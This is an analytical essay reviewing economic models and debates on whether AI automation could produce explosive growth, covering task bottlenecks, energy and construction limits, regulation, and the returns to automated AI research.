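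If research could improve either task equally well, this choice would prevent the slowdown from the Baumol effect. Suppose there is enough research to improve one task by 4% a year, or both by 2%. Growth fades towards zero if all the research goes to one task, but output grows by 2% a year indefinitely if researchers divide it evenly, even though σ is the same in both cases. For output to grow by 30% a year, both tasks would have to improve by 30% a year, which would take far more research, or far more productive research, even if it were directed well.

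Defenders of the weak-link view can answer that these incentives are not new. Healthcare and education have taken a large and growing share of spending for decades, so anyone who made them much more productive could have become very rich, yet their productivity has risen slowly. Jones and Tonetti's figures for past automation also already reflect firms' efforts to direct research at expensive tasks. This reply is strong if progress in those sectors is slow because it is difficult, but weaker if it was slow because it required machines with general intelligence, which no amount of research money could buy until recently.

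Coey also questions whether the other numbers in the model would stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ. With Jones and Tonetti's published figures, raising φ from −2 to about −1.8 would push their central case past the threshold for an explosion. There is little evidence yet on how much AI changes these numbers, and Coey cites only accumulating anecdotes.

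Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input, alongside machines and people, with its own investment. In the model, however, a new way of doing a task is equivalent to a better machine for that task. Digital workers could therefore speed up automation considerably, especially if investment in them grew quickly, but any essential task they could not do would remain a bottleneck.

Coey also points out that people often use AI to do a task together, whereas Jones and Tonetti assign each task to either a person or a machine. If AI made nurses twice as productive at the parts of nursing that only people can do, it would relieve a bottleneck without automating it. Such gains could raise the level of output a lot. But for output to keep growing 30% a year with a constant workforce, people would have to become 30% more productive at the remaining tasks every year, compared with the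 0.5% that Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

### New products in place of old ones

People can also get around a bottleneck by buying something else. A string quartet still needs four musicians, but recordings made music cheap without automating violin playing, because they let millions of people hear one performance. If enough people accept such replacements, the elasticity between whole products could be above 1 even if the elasticity between existing tasks is low. A bottleneck in making one product would then not cap total output.

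Agriculture shrank as a share of the economy when machines made it more productive, but Epoch AI's article gives the example of British textiles, whose share grew when machines made them cheaper during the Industrial Revolution. This suggests an elasticity above 1. But Britain exported much of its cloth, which the world as a whole cannot do, so the same thing might not happen if AI made some product cheap everywhere.

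Jones and Tonetti would instead describe a recording as a new way to do an old task. Their model would then already allow for many new products, because it treats them as improvements in machines. But a recording can't do some tasks, such as turning a patient over in bed. The disagreement is then about how many tasks have a replacement of this kind and how soon people will invent it.

New products can also create bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti mention computer repair, a task that did not exist before computers. Online shopping reduced the need for shop assistants but increased the need for delivery drivers. So new products weaken the case for a fixed ceiling, but they could just as easily move the bottleneck to another task as remove it.

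### Changes larger than any in the data

All these estimates come from fairly small changes, and σ could be different when one input becomes a thousand times as plentiful. The CES function keeps σ constant, mainly because this simplifies the mathematics.

The elasticity of substitution could fall as AI adds remote workers. Imagine an economy with 34 remote workers and 66 on-site workers. Anyone can do nine tenths of the work, but the other tenth has to be done on site. Each worker does one unit of work, so output is 100 units. If AI adds ten remote workers, output rises to 110, because some on-site workers can switch to the tasks that have to be done on site. An economist who studied this change would conclude that remote and on-site workers were perfect substitutes. But once AI has raised the number of remote workers to 594, all 66 on-site workers are doing tasks that have to be done on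 site. Output is then 660, and further remote workers add nothing.

The best reply to Epoch AI's estimate of 12.9 is probably that a high elasticity over a small range is compatible with a firm ceiling further on, because the tasks that are hardest to replace may be a small part of the economy today.

Computers, however, changed enormously, and their elasticity seems to have been fairly high. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, which is a surprisingly small drop. If computers had kept doing the same tasks and σ had been 0.3, even a tenfold fall in the price of computing would have cut their share to about 0.9%, and a hundredfold fall would have cut it to about 0.2%. A single elasticity would have to be 0.84 to explain the actual share in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

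The likely reason is that firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Jones and Tonetti count this as automation, not as a higher σ, so it does not contradict their model. But 0.3 is still far too low as a guide to what happens when a technology becomes very cheap and keeps spreading to new tasks. It is a better guide once there are no more tasks that the technology can take over.

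## What stays scarce when machines can do human work

If AI and robots could do every job, something other than labour would become scarce. Some kinds of scarcity limit how large the economy can get, and others limit how fast it can grow. A limit on size stops growth in the end, but it can leave room for an explosion first. If output can rise by a factor of $M$ before it reaches the limit, growth of 30% a year can last for

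$$\frac{\ln M}{\ln 1.3}\ \text{years}.$$

An economy growing 30% a year takes about nine years to grow tenfold, 18 to grow a hundredfold and 26 to grow a thousandfold. A limit on speed, such as the time it takes to build power plants, could keep growth below 30% from the start, however large the economy might eventually become.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and judged how likely each was to block it. The table's middle column adds the kind of limit each argument implies.

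| Argument | What it would limit | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Speed, or size if laws reserve tasks for people | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Size or speed | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | Speed | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | Size | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Measured output only | 10–33% |
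| Research is harder than expected | Speed | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Size | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Neither, but it lowers the starting odds | 1–10% |
| Physics sets fundamental limits | Size | 1–10% |

The main reasons they give for not being more confident of explosive growth are regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, and the speed of automation.

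Even an enormous gain in output may not produce explosive growth if it arrives slowly. If full automation multiplied output by 10,000, growth would average 12% a year over 80 years and 30% over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, and at that pace average growth would be close to the 30% threshold. They also expect the gains to come late. Suppose machines take over 1% of today's human tasks every year, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and σ is 0.5. Growth then passes 30% once people do less than about 8% of the tasks. This late surge depends on automation continuing at the same pace until the end. In Jones and Tonetti's account of the past, machines take over a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which produces no surge.

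### Energy and land

Erdil and Besiroglu divide the sunlight that reaches the Earth by the energy people use, and find room for energy use to rise about a thousandfold. Their inputs are inaccurate. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, four times their figure, and people use about 20 terawatts, half their figure. The ratio is therefore nearly 9,000. (Elsewhere in the paper they imply 10,000.)

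But nobody can capture all of that sunlight. The physicist Tom Murphy made a more practical estimate on his blog, Do the Math (2011). He left out the 30% of sunlight that the planet reflects, put solar panels only on land, and assumed that they turn 20% of the light into power. This gives about 7,000 terawatts, or 350 times present use. Murphy's own multiple was 600 because he used a lower figure for energy use. So a thousandfold rise is roughly the right order of magnitude, but optimistic for panels on land.

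The next table assumes that energy use rises as fast as output.

| Solar panels cover | Energy compared with present use | Years to reach the limit at 3% growth | Years to reach the limit at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 3.5 times | 42 | 5 |
| 10% of land | 35 times | 120 | 14 |
| All land | 350 times | 198 | 22 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 1,000 times | 234 | 26 |

The supply of sunlight clearly does not rule out explosive growth. Even a large error in the thousandfold figure changes the timing by only a few years. The amount of land people would give up for solar panels matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu put the area of towns and other built-up land at about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly 1% of all land. Covering an equal area with panels would support 30% growth for only five years. Nuclear power, more efficient panels, and panels at sea or in space would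 all raise the limit.

Energy can also limit the speed of growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points to the energy payback time of solar panels, the time a panel takes to generate the energy needed to make another one. If the payback time is $T$ years and a share $f$ of all energy goes into making panels, the number of panels grows at a rate of $f/T$ per year.

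Suppose the payback time is one year, roughly right for modern panels. Growth of 30% a year would then take about 26% of all energy, which is a heavy burden but feasible. Even if the economy used energy for nothing else, doubling every month would require a payback time of about six weeks, and doubling every week would require ten days. Payback time is therefore a strong objection to the doublings within weeks that Vinding associates with Model 1, but a weak objection to growth of 30% a year.

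Peter McCluskey, in his Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects that after 2030 the weak links will mostly be things like energy and will no longer include human labour. Considering only the payback time of solar panels, an energy bottleneck is compatible with his forecast of 30% growth by 2040. But growth also depends on how quickly anyone can build the panels, the factories that make them and everything else.

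### How fast an automated economy can build

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of building speed. Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could expand together fastest if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything.

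One estimate is that output could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017 and no new technology. With construction delays included, it could still double in well under two years, which means growth of more than 41% a year.

A cruder calculation makes the result less surprising. With the capital stock and depreciation rate in Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy that reinvested all its output would expand its capital by 35% a year. No economy does this today because people want to consume most of their output and extra factories would have no workers. Binder's economy grows even faster, presumably because it makes machinery, materials and energy instead of consumer goods, and these take less capital to produce.

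Explosive growth does not require reinvesting all output, which would be unrealistic. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, or grow by 52% a year. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, it could grow by 30% a year by reinvesting about a third. People now consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

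Vinding describes growth as a network of tools, each of which needs many others. The input-output tables used in this calculation describe such a network, under the assumption that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0). The calculation still produces explosive growth, because an automated economy can make more of every input at once.

Vinding also argues that many technologies are close to their physical limits. Transistors cannot shrink much further, and electric motors, pumps and power lines already waste only around a tenth of the energy they handle. A motor that is 90% efficient can improve by at most 11%, so further growth in such areas has to come from building more. This objection counts against forecasts that rely on ever-better machines, including Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, but it does not affect Binder's estimate, which assumes no improvement in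 efficiency.

Delays are a more serious problem. Erdil and Besiroglu add them to a simple growth model in which new machines arrive some time after people decide to invest in them. If the average delay is $T$ years, their equations reduce to

$$g+Tg^2=a,$$

where $a$ is the growth rate without delays and $g$ is the rate with them, both compounded continuously. Converted to ordinary annual rates, the formula gives the following results.

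| Average delay | Growth if the economy would otherwise grow by 50% a year | Growth if it would otherwise grow by 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 60% |
| 2 years | 30% | 48% |
| 5 years | 22% | 33% |
| 10 years | 17% | 24% |

Delays hurt a fast-growing economy more, because the machines arriving this year were ordered when the economy was much smaller. An average delay of ten years would keep growth in both economies well below 30%. Large power stations and mines can easily take that long, while a factory or a solar farm can take much less.

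Growth would start more slowly than these figures suggest, because today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double after the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work (19% annual growth), and another two years to double again (41%). If output needed electricity in fixed proportion, the power supply would hold growth below 30% a year for about the first four years, but not after that. Machinery prices would also rise at first, as investors competed for the same tools and construction workers.

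Robots themselves could multiply more quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a robot able to replace a worker on \$50,000 a year could earn its owner at least \$250,000. Binder calculates that a \$30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people who earn \$30 an hour. Returns like these could make the number of robots double within months, but they depend on today's wages and would fall as robots became plentiful. The economy would grow more slowly than the number of robots, because it also needs mines, factories and power.

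MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some living things copy themselves far faster than any factory, and that certain floating plants double their mass in under two days. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, someone proposes growing small biological robots as fast as fruit flies and merging them into larger ones. These organisms suggest that physics allows fast self-copying, but they are weak evidence of what engineers could build this century.

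Raw materials look like a milder constraint. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, according to Binder. If its costs rose tenfold and nobody could economise on minerals, mining would make up about 9% of total costs, and the economy would produce about 8% less from the same resources. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that replacing all fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years, which is still growth of about 40% a year.

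The input-output method's main weakness is that it works with averages. A table of 402 industries can obscure a single supplier such as ASML, which took decades to learn how to make its machines. AI might learn faster, but the tables don't show that it would. Binder also measures physical output and deliberately does not convert it into GDP. His result is strong evidence that the physical economy could expand at explosive rates, but weaker evidence about GDP growth.

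### Experiments that nobody can hurry

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would bring explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least ten years. Clancy took this to mean that income per person would grow 20% a year. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20% because he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the automation of tasks.

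Many of these bottlenecks involve time. Crops need a season to grow, diseases take years to progress, and engineers learn from a rocket only after they have built and launched it. A robot may even have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, since the necessary data do not exist until someone does the work. (This last delay is probably the easiest to overcome, because developers can copy one trained system to any number of robots.)

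Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with six months of analysis and six months of testing. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project takes five years instead of ten. Besiroglu answers that a richer economy could also run many tests at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. If that reduced the ten rounds to four, the project would take two years. If all research worked like this, technology that now improves by 1% a year would improve by about 5% a year. That would be a very large change by historical standards, but 5% is still far short of 30%.

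However, explosive growth does not depend on technology improving that fast. Binder assumes no research at all. Slow experiments limit growth from new ideas, but an automated economy could still build more of the things we already know how to make.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. He argues that Erdil and Besiroglu's result then no longer holds, because any fixed input makes growth slow down. That is correct, but the slowdown can take a long time. In the model with land as the only fixed input and σ = 1, suppose research adds nothing, land's share of income is 10% and growth starts at 50% a year. Growth stays above 30% until the capital stock has risen 78-fold, or about 6,000-fold if land's share is 5%. Hammond's argument is therefore a strong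 objection to the prediction that output becomes infinite, but a much weaker one to the prediction of several decades of very fast growth.

He also argues that adding inputs can raise total output but not output per person, as the record of many countries suggests. That rule does not apply to machine workers, because they do not add to the population.

### Laws and institutions

A law that makes builders wait for a permit lengthens the delay in the earlier formula, which slows growth. A law that reserves a task for people, such as a ban on AI judges, creates a permanent human bottleneck and limits the size of the economy instead. Clancy's examples include planning permission, clinical trials, approval for self-flying aircraft, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. He expects governments to update such rules eventually, but only as fast as democratic politics allows.

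Erdil and Besiroglu think that controls on AI would work about as well as controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed their spread without stopping it. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers took both abroad, and the government gave up. This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is less informative about whether a country can restrain itself, as several have done with nuclear power.

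They also argue that controls would get harder to enforce as AI became cheaper. In the debate, Besiroglu says that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs \$100 million to train today would cost about \$10,000 in ten years, and governments would have to watch far more people.

Binder adds that a single permissive country would be enough, because the rewards are so large that "someone would say yes." One country could indeed raise world growth sharply. If it started with a tenth of world output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% within seven years, because by then that country would account for most of the world economy. But it would need enough land, energy and materials of its own, or trading partners willing to supply a rival that was rapidly overtaking them.

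Hammond doubts that present institutions could survive growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in single years, so 30% is only twice a rate already reached. Hammond objects that China started from a much lower base, and he compares faster growth at the frontier to a car going from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which would kill the driver. But if an automated economy grew by multiplying existing factories, its growth would be more like China's catch-up than like growth through invention. Hammond's worry about institutions is harder to answer. New power lines and mines need land, and building them this fast would probably mean overriding many people's objections and property rights.

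The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that societies already fail to make good use of the ideas they have. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Bloom and his co-authors argued that this was because research had become harder. But Teresa Fort and four co-authors, using more than four decades of data on American firms, found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much as they used to. Something else that affects all firms has been slowing their growth.

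The Economic Innovation Group suggests the cause could be slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, slower labour force growth, or regulation and political influence that protect large firms. If so, adding millions of AI researchers would not automatically raise growth.

This evidence both strengthens and weakens the case for explosive growth. If ideas are not getting harder to find, the returns to research are higher than one third, which makes the condition for an explosion easier to meet. But an obstacle not yet clearly identified may keep new ideas from raising output. AI that could do every job would remove at least one candidate, slow labour force growth, and might also help ideas to spread. Political protection for established firms would be more likely to remain, and AI could strengthen it, since Clancy expects lobbyists and advertisers to use AI against one another without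 adding to output.

Clancy thinks that different obstacles will hold back different industries, though he does not claim that any one of them is decisive. He also expects the Baumol effect to shrink the share of the economy held by industries that face no obstacles. Besiroglu replies that a resource can block growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and is so scarce that great effort could not increase its supply tenfold. Energy does not meet the last condition. Permission to build might meet all three, at least in some countries. But the test applies to one resource at a time, so it does not really address Clancy's point that many small delays add up.

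### Work that people want from people

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They also go to live concerts when they could hear a better performance at home. If buyers want a person to do the work, better machines cannot automate it.

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of today's tasks are like this. With a σ of 0.7 between goods, and with displaced workers moving into these tasks, automating everything else would raise output by a factor of about 2,000 to 20,000. In what they consider a pessimistic case, people keep 25% of tasks and σ is one third. Output would then rise eightfold, enough for 30% annual growth for eight years, but it would only double if no workers moved. That σ is slightly higher than Jones and Tonetti's central value, so this case may be fairly realistic.

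No data support the figure of 5% to 10%, and Hammond's example of coffee shops suggests it could be too low. Machines can already make coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn more than \$17 an hour. The Baumol effect could also raise the share of spending on this kind of service.

Hammond argues more broadly that consumption limits growth, because even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. This limits the size of the economy, but the limit is probably some way off. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold increase alone would take about nine years.

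GDP also includes new machines, whether or not consumers benefit from them. If half of all spending went on investment goods and their quantity rose by 52% a year, they alone would add 26 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Hammond thinks such an economy would collapse, because investment only pays if someone eventually buys what it produces. Binder expects governments and companies to keep reinvesting anyway to avoid falling behind their rivals. This competition could sustain demand for a long time, even if consumers gained little from it.

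### Growth that follows computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work is essential for unhindered growth, while supplementary work is not, however much people value it. Once AI can do all work, the economy in his model eventually automates every bottleneck, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Total output then takes a simple form,

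$$Y=aQ+bL,$$

where $Q$ is computing power, $L$ is human labour, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much each contributes. Since the number of people changes little, growth comes to depend on how fast computing power expands.

The change can be gradual. If computing power starts at a 10% share of output and grows by 50% a year, it adds five percentage points to growth at first. After ten years it accounts for 86% of output, and output grows by 43% a year. Wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero even though people still have jobs. When Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research, growth continues even if the population shrinks, but output does not become infinite.

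Restrepo's model differs from Jones and Tonetti's mainly in what it counts as essential. A kindergarten teacher can hold back the whole economy in their model, but in his, teaching may be supplementary work that never does. Fortune (2026) summarised his argument as the claim that most jobs are not important enough to automate. Binder and McCluskey similarly say that babysitting or professional sport does not affect how fast industry can expand. All three are probably right about physical output, but GDP growth depends on what people buy. If people spend most of their income on teachers and carers, GDP will grow slowly whether or not industry needs those jobs.

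*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects that physical work may need far more computing power than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is an old observation in robotics that perception and movement are harder for machines than calculation. In the paper's example, computing power grows by about 20% a year, and machines can do all cognitive work after about 12 years but not all physical work until year 92. People remain a bottleneck until then.

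That long wait depends on two questionable assumptions. The example assumes that an hour of physical work takes $10^{21}$ computer operations, which is about 280 times what a human brain performs in that time, by the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use. It also assumes that computing power grows slowly. If computing power doubled every year, machines could do all physical work after 27 years, even at the paper's high estimate of the computation needed.

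Computing power is thus the single bottleneck in Restrepo's model once machines have taken over the essential work, much as human thinking is in Vinding's Model 1. But computing power is an industrial product, and supplying more of it takes chip factories, data centres and electricity, each of which can run short in turn. If electricity were the scarcest and its supply grew by 19% a year, as in the first years of Binder's simulation, computing power would grow by 19% a year unless chips became more efficient. If chips also performed 30% more operations per unit of energy each year, computing power would grow by 55% a year.

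## Whether AI research itself has one bottleneck or several

Chip factories and power plants limit how fast computing power can grow, but better software lets the same chips do more. AI can increasingly do the research that improves software, and an improved system can start work on its successor almost immediately. Forecasts of the fastest AI progress rely on this loop because new software, unlike new hardware, doesn't take years to build.

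In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument treats thinking as the only bottleneck in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that even full automation may not lead to an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise too quickly, or research may run short of computing power or data.

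### The loop and its threshold

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the loop in its simplest form. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $C$ the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is $L=CA$, because doubling either one doubles the work done. The usual equation for ideas then becomes

$$\dot A\propto L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}=C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

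Here λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing power held constant, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\beta$, are above 1. From here on, "software explosion" means an acceleration that sustains itself in this way, without more computing power or more human researchers.

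This threshold is higher than the one for the economy, where $r$ had to exceed only the income share of the inputs that investment cannot increase. In a software explosion nobody buys more machines, so all the growth has to come from better software. The usual estimate of $r$ for the economy, one third, would be far too low to meet this threshold.

AI research seems to have higher returns than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates from several kinds of software. The last two columns below are calculated from the equation above, with λ = 1 and efficiency initially tripling each year.

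| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never | |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12.5 years | $10^{15}$-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4 years | 70,000-fold |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 years | 130-fold |

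An $r$ of 1.07 technically satisfies the condition, but efficiency would have to improve a thousand trillion times before progress became ten times as fast. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If software efficiency has any limit, a loop with $r$ barely above 1 would probably reach it before progress sped up much. With $r$ near 1.9, a much smaller improvement in efficiency would make progress ten times as fast.

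Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use a range of 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that if no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The simple loop comes close to that speedup only at the top of their range. Presumably their figure includes an initial jump, since they think one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

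The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. Ord points out that each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, and proves that output can't become infinite by a definite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be alarmingly fast with a fixed generation time. If each generation takes three months, and the first four multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency is 1,024 times as high after a year.

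Chan and colleagues note that long training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an already trained model or by finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much time either method will save.

### Several technologies at once

Software improves alongside other technologies. Better chips run more AI researchers, and AI researchers can help design better chips. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when progress accelerates across a network of such links.

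As Cunningham and colleagues present the result, one first makes a matrix $M$. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one stock, such as hardware quality, speeds up the improvement of another, such as software. Growth then sustains its own acceleration when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For two technologies,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix},$$

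and if neither can sustain an acceleration alone ($a$ and $d$ are both below 1), the condition reduces to

$$bc>(1-a)(1-d).$$

The left side measures how much the two technologies help each other, and the right side measures how far they fall short of sustaining progress on their own. If $a$ and $d$ are both 0.7, progress in either technology alone would slow down. But if each also helps the other with a strength of 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.09, so progress in both accelerates. If better software speeds up hardware research but better hardware doesn't speed up software research, the left side is zero and progress slows down.

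An estimate of $r$ below 1 for software therefore doesn't settle whether AI could produce explosive growth, because hardware might make up the difference. That would be slower, because chips take time to manufacture.

This is the benchmark without bottlenecks, in which each link stays equally strong. When research tasks are complements, the links weaken as AI runs out of tasks it can do, unless automation keeps up. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even though some tasks always remain. The question is then how fast automation would have to be.

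### The tasks people still do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. People can do every research task, machines can do some of them, and the tasks are complements. He finds that if machines get 1% better at their tasks, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by machines' share of the laboratory's spending, so if machines account for 20% of spending, research speeds up by 0.2%.

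That share cannot exceed the fraction of tasks that machines do, and it falls as machines improve, which is the Baumol effect within a laboratory. With σ = 0.5, his formula gives these speeds relative to a laboratory that employs only people.

| Share of research tasks machines do | Machines 10 times as cost-effective as people | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
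| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |

Research speeds up enormously only if machines both take on more tasks and get better at them. When machines do half the tasks, making them better at those tasks speeds up research only a little. In the first column, raising their share from 90% to 99% also has little effect, because the machines aren't good enough at the tasks.

Tadepalli turns this into a condition for a software explosion. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of computing power does on automated tasks, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Models with a single measure of progress merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading scientist. With the two kept apart, there are two returns to research:

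$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta},\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}.$$

A 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Both $r_E$ and $r_C$ have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks and can never run enough AI researchers for all of them.

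In Tadepalli's model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, progress can explode even if people always do some tasks, as long as the share of tasks they do shrinks quickly enough. The required speed depends on σ. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to the recent past, when research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. It counts only automation due to better software.

| σ between research tasks | Share of remaining human tasks that AI must take over each year |
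|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's choice, from *GATE*) | 28% |

These rates are far higher than the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business, or even their 4% for the computer industry. AI research could plausibly be different, since nearly all of it happens on computers.

No complete list of AI research tasks is public, so Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation indirectly. METR's tests measure the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The spread of task lengths in the tests implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the trend to software and the rest to more computing power. Counting only the software share, AI automates 69% of remaining tasks a year, which is above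 every threshold in the table. The central estimate of $r_C$ is 3.45.

This estimate is probably generous to AI. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR selected for testing, and real research may contain a larger share of very long projects. The method also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Deciding which of twenty ideas deserves a month of computing time might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, but AI could still be bad at it.

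Efficiency looks like the tighter constraint, with a central $r_E$ of 1.07. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced a software explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The warning is justified because estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

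The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, a large omission that the paper acknowledges. The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment.

### Computing power for experiments

AI laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's share in 2024 was 90%, with the other 10% going to the final training of its products. If a new idea is useless until somebody tests it at scale, a million automated researchers could end up waiting for the same chips. Running those researchers would also take up chips.

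Whether this stops the loop depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments. Another estimate in the same paper is that researchers' salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of developing a leading model. Given that share, if σ between researchers and experiments were 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers would raise total research effort by only 50%. If σ were above 1, adding researchers could raise it without limit.

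In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Their estimates don't agree. Tadepalli describes them as ranging from fixed proportions to values where the two inputs are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as training runs get bigger.

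A made-up laboratory shows why this question can reverse the answer. Over some period, computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratory buys 30 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw computing power, σ is

$$\frac{\ln 30}{\ln 10}\approx1.5,$$

so the two look like good substitutes. But suppose a useful experiment has to keep pace with the largest training runs and now takes 100 times as much computation. Each experiment has become ten times as expensive, and the laboratory runs only 0.3 times as many per researcher. Now σ is

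$$\frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.1}\approx0.5,$$

and they look like complements. The laboratory has bought exactly the same things in both cases.

Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments need to grow this way. Small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research might improve the extrapolation. It seems hard to be confident in either view until someone outside the laboratories can see better data.

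Cunningham and colleagues suggest some ways to measure how much a shortage of researchers or computing power slows AI research. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more of one or the other and compare their progress, which would be expensive. It could also ask its managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be less reliable but cost almost nothing.

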